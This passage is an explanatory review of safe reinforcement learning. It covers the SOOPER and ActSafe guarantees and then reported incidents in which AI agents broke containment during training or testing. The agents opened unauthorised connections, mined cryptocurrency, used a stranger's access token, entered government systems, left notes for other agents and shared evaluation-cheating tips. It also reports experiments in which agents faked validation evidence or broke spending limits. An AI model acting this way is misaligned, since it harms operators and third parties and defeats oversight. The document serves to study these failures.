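where d is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over until the end of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and a race car has already used 4, both discounted. The car could pass an obstacle on a familiar line or on one it has never driven.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Penalty for uncertainty | Total | Result |
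|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Familiar line | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | the car takes the action |
| New line | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | the prior policy takes over |

The forecast is 5 for the familiar line and 7 for the new one. The predicted costs are equal, so the car rejects the new line only because its model is less certain about it. As the car drives on neighbouring lines, the model also improves on the new one. Once the uncertainty penalty falls to 2, the total is 9 and the car may try the new line.

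The switch comes in time because the check at the previous step already included the cost of following the prior policy from the next state onwards. If the car's previous action passed with a total of 8.5, its expected cost is still at most 8.5 if it now falls back. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, back to the start of the episode, where the prior policy on its own is within the budget by assumption. The safe guide's control-switch rule, in contrast, switches only after a first unsafe step.

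### Exploring inside the model

The agent trains its new policy on imagined episodes, in which it can try dangerous actions without harm. An episode ends when the agent proposes an action that would fail the check. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there.

Suppose the prior policy would earn 20 points from a certain corner. If the agent cuts the corner too sharply, the imagined episode ends and it receives 20. If it finds a line that passes the check and earns 30, it learns to take that line, but if no line earns more than 20, it learns to leave the corner to the prior policy. The check enforces the budget, so the agent can train inside the model with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and no Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two tasks, the agent's costs stayed high because its training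 no longer included any signal that it was triggering the fallback.

The agent also receives extra reward inside the model for going where the model is uncertain:

$$\text{reward in the model}+\left(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}}\right)\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert$$

Without this bonus, an agent might never collect the data needed for the best policy to pass the check, since some of that data may come from places with little reward of their own. In tests, the agent performed best with a moderate bonus. It explored too little with a small bonus and spent too much time exploring with a large one.

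The resulting policy therefore also seeks out uncertainty in the real environment, but only through actions that pass the check.

### What the theorems guarantee

By Theorem 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is within the budget in every episode of learning. If δ is 0.05, the chance that this holds throughout training is at least 95%. This is a stronger guarantee than a 5% chance of failure in each episode, which would make a failure almost certain within 100 episodes.

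The guarantee still covers only the expected cost per episode, so individual episodes can exceed the budget, and total harm can grow with the length of training. Discounting also gives less weight to harm that occurs later in an episode. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a collision at the start. Wendl and colleagues say that limiting the probability of reaching particular states is an open problem.

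Theorem 2 adds a bound on cumulative regret, the reward lost over the whole of learning:

$$R(N)\le\mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

Here N is the number of episodes, and Γ is the most that about N log N observations could reveal about the environment. If Γ stayed constant and the bound were 100√N, the agent would lose at most 10 points per episode on average over 100 episodes, and at most 1 point per episode over 10,000. In smooth environments, Γ grows very slowly. But if it grows faster than about the seventh root of N, the bound grows faster than N and no longer shows that the agent improves.

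The proof splits the lost reward into what the agent loses by falling back when its policy was safe and what it loses by planning with an inaccurate model. The model's uncertainty limits both losses and shrinks as data accumulates.

The bound also depends on how much room the best policy leaves in the budget for a switch to the prior policy. This margin appears squared in the denominator, so halving it can quadruple the bound.

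### When an assumption fails

Most of the assumptions concern how much the agent can infer about places it has not visited. Wendl and colleagues assume that the environment's dynamics are smooth and that their complexity is below a known limit. This excludes cases like the two buildings that are identical except at one doorway, and Cohen and colleagues' environment that changes on the next try. If the real environment resembles either case, the model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, and the check will then allow a fatal action.

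The theorem also requires the reward and the cost to change gradually from one state to the next, at a rate with a known limit. But in Safety Gym the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, and in the race car task it jumps when the car hits an obstacle. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to these tasks, and the good results in them are separate evidence that the method works.

The model's uncertainty has to be realistic as well. If all its networks make the same mistake, their spread is small, the penalty is small and the forecast is too low. Wendl and colleagues found the spread reliable in practice, but that is an observation about their tasks. The theorem also requires a large weight for uncertainty:

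$$\lambda=\bar C\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

where m is the number of variables that describe the state, β sets the width of the model's error bars, and C̄ depends mainly on the highest possible cost per step. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step then adds almost 6 to the forecast, more than half of a budget of 10. An agent with this weight would rarely depart from the prior policy until its model was nearly exact. When Wendl and colleagues varied λ in a task with a swinging pole, higher values kept the cost reliably within the budget and lower values gave better performance.

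The analysis also assumes that random disturbances are normally distributed and add to the next state. This assumption seems to matter less. Wendl and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions, which range from −1 to 1, with uniform noise of up to 0.25. SOOPER stayed within the budget without losing performance, even though the prior policies had been trained without this noise.

The most important assumption is that the prior policy is safe in the target environment. A prior policy from a simulator could violate this assumption if it had the same fault as the guide that learned to brake with an empty cargo bed. The loaded robot would then have a cost of 30 per episode, which exceeds the budget of 10.

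At first the forecast is far too low because it comes from the simulator. The check lets the robot explore, and when the robot falls back on the prior policy, that policy drives it into a shelf. After some collisions, the model learns the true braking distance and the forecast rises to about 30. Every action now fails the check at the first step, so the prior policy controls every episode from start to finish and keeps hitting shelves. The robot can't learn a better policy inside the model either, because each imagined episode ends immediately.

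To prevent this, the engineers have to train the prior policy for a range of environments that includes the real one. They could, for instance, vary the simulated robot's braking strength by a factor of two. But they can't tell from the simulator whether the range is wide enough. Zubia and colleagues had the same difficulty with changes in mass and friction.

Wendl and colleagues also assume that the prior policy has no higher expected cost than the best policy from any state. If this is false, the agent stays safe but may never learn the best policy. Suppose the best policy would drive a car across a narrow bridge at a cost of 1, but the prior policy would incur a cost of 12 there. With a budget of 10, the car may never enter the bridge, because the prior policy could not safely take over on it. SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those that allow a safe takeover at every step.

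SOOPER also requires someone to reset the agent after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of learning in one continuous run without resets.

### ActSafe and the reward lost while exploring

An earlier algorithm, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), also guarantees safety in every episode of learning. It assumes that the agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe, since "without any prior knowledge about the system, ensuring safety is unrealistic". Like SOOPER, ActSafe learns a model with uncertainty estimates and judges safety by the worst environment consistent with the data.

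It maintains a set of policies that it considers safe, and adds a new policy if

$$\text{worst-case cost of a safe policy}+\text{distance to the new policy}\le d$$

The distance between two policies, which is based on how differently they act, limits how much their costs can differ. Suppose the budget is 10, a safe policy has a worst-case cost of 6, and a better policy is at a distance of 5 from it. The sum is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the agent may not use the better policy. Once more data has reduced the safe policy's worst-case cost to 4, the sum is 9 and the agent may use it.

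In its first stage, expansion, ActSafe ignores the task's reward and runs whichever safe policy will let it learn most about the environment. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward, using policies from the enlarged set. As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent is safe in all episodes and that its policy after the expansion stage is close to the best one it could safely reach.

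This is a bound on simple regret only. Suppose the best policy earns 10 points per episode, and ActSafe earns 2 points in each of 1,000 episodes of expansion before settling on a policy that earns 9.9. Its simple regret is 0.1, but during expansion it earned 8,000 fewer points than the best policy would have. SOOPER's bound also limits this loss, because the agent pursues the task's reward and information about the environment at the same time.

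ActSafe's guarantee can require a very large number of expansion episodes. The number grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. Halving the permitted error multiplies it by at least four. This is a worst-case analysis, and a real agent may need far fewer episodes. In experiments on Safety Gym and other tasks, some with camera images as input, a practical version of ActSafe had significantly fewer constraint violations than other methods.

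Both algorithms keep the expected cost within the budget, and SOOPER's additional guarantee concerns reward. But a long expansion stage can also increase total harm, because each episode in that stage may use up the budget before the agent starts working on its task.

### Experiments with simulated and real robots

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with two methods that have no safety guarantee during learning, CRPO and the Lagrangian method Primal-Dual. All four methods used the same kind of learned model and started from the same prior policy. In most experiments, the researchers trained each method five times and estimated its cost by averaging over 128 episodes at a time.

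| Task | Source of the prior policy | Result for SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | simulator with different physics | within the budget in all five |
| Swinging up a pole, seen through a camera | simulator with different physics | within the budget, nearly optimal |
| Simulated Point robot in Safety Gym | 2 million recorded steps | within the budget, better than all baselines |
| Real race car | simulator | within the budget, about twice the prior policy's reward |
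| Real race car | 25,000 recorded steps | within the budget, nearly optimal |

In the five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues recorded the highest average cost each method reached during training. This measure suits a guarantee that has to hold in every episode, because it captures high costs early in training even if later costs are low. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget in all five tasks. In each task, it also improved on the prior policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the budget. The paper plots these comparisons but doesn't list the values, so the size of SOOPER's advantage is hard to state.

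For these tasks, the researchers trained the prior policies in simulators with randomly varied physics, and added to the cost wherever the variants disagreed about the next state. This made the policies cautious where the real physics might matter. For the Point robot, they trained a model on the recorded steps and similarly penalised its uncertainty.

The real race car has to reach a goal behind three tyres, and its controller makes 60 decisions per second. The cost of hitting a tyre rises with the car's kinetic energy. Delays in the steering and in the position measurements make the task harder. With a prior policy from a simulator, the car's cost, averaged over five training runs, stayed within the budget throughout training, while its reward roughly doubled.

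The test of recorded data on the same car used about ten minutes of real driving. The policy from the simulator drove the car during the recording, so this experiment also depended on a simulator good enough for real use. The cost during SOOPER's training doesn't include any collisions during the recording.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues separated the prior policy's two roles, as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. They halved the goal's size in a Safety Gym task, which made the goal harder to find.

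| Starting point for learning | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | prior policy | safe, learned fastest |
| Prior policy | braking to a stop | safe, learned more slowly |
| No prior knowledge | prior policy | did not learn the task in 200 episodes |
| No prior knowledge | braking to a stop | did not learn the task in 200 episodes |

A simple brake was therefore enough for safety in this task, but the agent needed the transferred skill to find the smaller goal. When the researchers kept SOOPER's check and trained the policy with CRPO, the agent remained safe but learned more slowly and performed worse.

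In a harder Safety Gym task, SOOPER also stayed within the budget and reached the same optimal performance with each of three prior policies of different quality. However, the researchers had made all three cautious enough for the target environment. They report no experiment in which the prior policy itself exceeds the budget, so the results don't show how much harm SOOPER would do if its main assumption were false.

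## ROME: a language-model agent that caused harm during training

SOOPER starts from a policy that engineers have good reason to consider safe, but developers of language-model agents usually start from a model trained on vast amounts of text and code, without knowing which of its possible actions are dangerous. Teams at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained one such agent, ROME, to do programming tasks. During training, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

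### From predicting text to running commands

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing one token after another. The developers' technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes three stages of training, starting from an existing Alibaba model:

1. The model learned to predict about 800 billion tokens of further material, including program code and recordings of stronger models at work.
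2. It learned to imitate about a million selected examples of good work.
3. It practised on programming tasks by reinforcement learning. The developers selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty for this stage.

This is transfer in the same sense as it was for the robot arms that learned from recordings before they practised. The source tasks are prediction and imitation, and the target task is completing programming tasks for reward.

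In each episode of the third stage, the agent receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output is added to the text the agent uses to write its next command. At the end, the agent receives a positive reward only if its work passes all of a set of unit tests (short programs that check the result).

The agent has no Q-values for ranking commands. It explores because it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes writes a command other than the most probable one. Pretraining makes these commands far more likely to work. Suppose a working command is 20 tokens long. An agent that picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would almost never write it, but a pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.7 would write it about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7^20). The novice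 robot in the first section did little damage because it hardly left the loading bay, whereas a pretrained agent's unusual actions are often working commands, which may or may not be safe.

These commands run on real computers. ROME's developers ran each task in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage, and limited each sandbox's access to the network. Their system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. A command that gets past these limits can affect the company's other machines or someone else's.

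### The firewall alerts

During training, ROME issued commands that probed the internal network and produced traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the developers compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had issued the commands.

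In one case, the agent connected a company server to an outside computer, which could have let outsiders bypass the firewall. It also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. According to the developers, no prompt asked for either action and the tasks required neither. They learned of the problem from security alerts, not from training curves. They do not explain how the agent got past the sandbox's limits, or report the number of episodes or amount of computing time lost.

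According to the technical report, the team responded mainly by creating new training data. The developers sorted the problems in their logs into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They then built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a malicious file in a code repository, and wrote example solutions that avoided them. Later versions could learn from these solutions by imitation and reinforcement learning, so the agent in the incident probably predates the version Alibaba released. The researchers also placed tighter restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

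The Axios headline overstates the evidence. The developers document commands, network traffic and diverted processors. They write that the mining "quietly" took computing power, but they describe no attempt to hide it and no plan to escape. Live Science's headline, *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, also wrongly implies that the agent was being tested, when it was in training. The developers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests a means to an end, but passing a unit test does not require cryptocurrency, and the developers name no goal that mining could have served.

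### What the task reward could register

The company lost computing time meant for training. Its network also had a possible entry point that the company didn't know about, and the developers mention legal and reputational risks. None of this affects whether a repaired program passes its tests. If mining slowed a task until it timed out, the reward would fall, but only to the level of an ordinary wrong answer.

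The reward could even have strengthened the behaviour by accident. ROME's developers built their algorithm on REINFORCE, a standard method that changes the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{k}\nabla\log\pi(c_k\mid s_k)\right]$$

where τ is an episode, R is its reward, c is one of the agent's actions and s is everything that came before it. In words, when an episode succeeds, every action in it becomes somewhat more probable, including those that contributed nothing. The developers' final algorithm gives less credit to actions far from the end, but the credit in a successful episode is still positive.

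Suppose 40% of episodes pass their tests, whether or not the agent mines. Successful episodes with mining make mining more likely, and successful episodes without it make it less likely. On average the two effects cancel out, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages mining. In a small sample, they may not cancel. If the agent mines in five episodes and four happen to pass, mining becomes more likely through luck alone.

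A separate cost signal of the kind used in Safety Gym would have registered the breaches. The team later matched alerts to episodes, so in principle it could have assigned a cost of 1 to each episode that set off an alert. But a signal based on firewall alerts would miss an agent that deleted files on its own machine, because a firewall monitors network traffic. Preventing the first breach would also require either prior knowledge, such as a list of permitted connections, or a secure sandbox.

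### Other breaches during training in 2026

OpenAI's agents also went beyond their intended limits during training. OpenAI describes several cases from May 2026 in its technical report on its models' later attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In one training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages.

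In further training runs that month, agents needed a missing database file. One left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Another looked for the file using a stranger's Hugging Face access token that was already exposed on the internet. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service.

Another case followed in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, an agent in training got out of an environment without internet access and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone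 stopped it by hand. OpenAI abandoned the training of that model and paused tool-use training for its most capable models until it had fixed the flaw. The queries themselves seem harmless, but the abandoned model and the pause were real losses that the task's reward did not measure.

Some incidents are harder to assign to a stage. In June, an OpenAI model had to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When it struggled to get the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service and retrieved internal files and credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying this happened during "internal training and evaluation", without separating the two. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities in September.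 Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The breach still led to a forensic investigation and a public apology.

The attack on Hugging Face in July happened during testing, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's agents were probably also being tested when they used a German wiki as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in evaluation tasks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Neither incident counts towards cost during learning, although both had consequences for the company. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The wiki incident led to a report to the European Commission, since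 EU law requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

### Exploration, inheritance or learning

In May, OpenAI's agents broke rules in ways that could have helped them finish their tasks, so a reward for finishing could have encouraged the rule-breaking. ROME's cryptocurrency mining was no use for finishing its tasks. The Tom's Hardware article *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* attributes the mining to exploration encouraged by reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the agent may have inherited the behaviour from its earlier training or learned it through reward, in which case it was not exploring.

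The mining could reflect both exploration and behaviour inherited from the training data. Random sampling may determine when the agent writes a mining command, but the agent can write a working command only because it has learned from text containing such commands. ROME's training material included code from about a million public repositories and recordings of other models using computers. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning made the behaviour more frequent. The behaviour recurred over several runs, which suggests more than a single unlucky sample, but a rare inherited behaviour would also recur if the agent ran enough episodes.

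The most direct test would be to run saved versions of the agent from before, during and after reinforcement learning on the same tasks in a sealed environment, and count the violations. If the rate stayed the same, the agent had inherited the behaviour, but if it rose, reinforcement learning had strengthened it, and the developers might learn why from the records of rewarded episodes. They could also make the agent always choose its most probable token, in which case any violation that still occurred would not be an exploratory action.

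Such a test needs many episodes. If an agent breaks out once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of finding nothing. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developers would need about 30,000 episodes without a violation. Their account of the incident doesn't compare the agent with the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't settle the matter.

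*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) made this comparison with a small language model in simulated office and software tasks. The instructions state the rules, and the agent can complete each task without breaking them, but a strategy that breaks them earns more reward. In the API task, the agent completes jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. In Allocation, it distributes resources over several periods without exceeding an authorised total. In Validation, it repairs a faulty product and publishes evidence that the repair works. It can fake this evidence by changing the checks or reusing an old report.

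| Task | Attempts | Violations before reinforcement learning | Violations after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Validation | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| Allocation | 48 | 24 | 42 |
| API, nine cases without an earlier violation | 36 | 0 | 32 |

In Allocation, the model already broke the rules half the time before reinforcement learning, so it had inherited much of this behaviour. In the other two tasks, nearly all of it appeared during reinforcement learning. The model had no violations in 36 earlier attempts there, but this means only that its earlier rate was probably below 8%. Training may have strengthened a rare behaviour instead of creating a new one.

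In another run, only a quarter of the practice episodes offered a profitable violation. By the end, the agent broke the request limit for profit in 47 of 48 attempts at the API task, but it did all the available work when it had permission for the extra requests. A researcher who tested it only with full permission would have seen a perfect result and no sign of the violations.

These experiments show that agents can learn to break rules when doing so increases their reward. They resemble OpenAI's incidents more than ROME's mining. The internal model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack had trained while the notes and the unintended internet access were available. In July, after OpenAI had blocked the earlier routes, agents using that model built a new message board by other means. This is consistent with the model having learned the habit in training, but capable agents could also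 have come up with the idea on their own.

### Whether a learned restriction carries over

If agents can learn to break rules, they may also learn to keep them, and the benefit would be greater if a restriction learned on one task held on others. Shen trained some agents on the task reward alone and others on

$$R_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,I$$

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the episode and 0 otherwise, and λ was set to 1. Like the self-driving car's fine in the Safety Gym section, λ has to exceed the extra reward that breaking the rules can earn.

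To test transfer, Shen trained two agents only on Validation, one with the penalty and one without, and then ran both on new Allocation tasks. The rules in the two tasks have little in common: one concerns honest evidence and the other a spending limit. The main measure was the share of attempts with a profitable violation, meaning one that earned more than any permitted strategy could. It was 45.2% for the agent trained on task reward alone and 27.4% for the agent trained with the penalty. The model before either kind of training puts this fall in perspective:

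| New Allocation tasks, 62 attempts each | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Profitable violations | 20 | 28 | 17 |
| All violations | 39 | 46 | 39 |

The agent trained with the penalty committed only three fewer profitable violations than the untrained model, which could easily be chance, and the total number of violations was the same. Most of the fall from 45.2% to 27.4% therefore comes from avoiding the damage that training on task reward alone would have done. The agent's behavior on the source task, Validation, was a poor guide to its behavior on the target task, Allocation. It had no violations in 48 attempts on Validation but broke a rule in 63% of attempts on Allocation.

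Shen found better transfer after training agents on Allocation and the API task and testing them on a release process in which the owner changes the rules for evidence and approval partway through. The untrained model completed the process without a violation in 67% of attempts, the agent trained on task reward alone in 53%, and the agent trained with the penalty in 89%. All three did the full amount of useful work. When the process also included changing permissions for an outside service, the figures were 42%, 45% and 56%. The restriction carried over in both cases, but the agent trained with the penalty still broke a rule in nearly half of its attempts at the harder version.

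The agents trained with the penalty remained willing to act when permitted, unlike some of the safe guides, which had become timid. On API tasks that allowed more requests, one of these agents used the extra requests without exceeding the limit in 45 of 48 attempts. It seems to have learned to act within the limit it was given, at least for this kind of rule.

All these rates describe saved policies, so they leave out violations during training. Those violations do no damage in Shen's simulated workflows, but each one could be a real breach on servers like ROME's.

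It also matters when the penalty starts. An agent trained with it from the beginning broke the request limit in 4 of 48 attempts. When Shen added the penalty only after an agent had learned to break the limit, the agent still broke it in 34 of 48 attempts after further training, compared with 44 for one that continued on task reward alone. The early-penalty and late-penalty results are only roughly comparable because the test cases and the amount of training differed. ROME's developers also acted after the behaviour had appeared, but they used demonstrations of safe work instead of a penalty, and Shen did not test that remedy.
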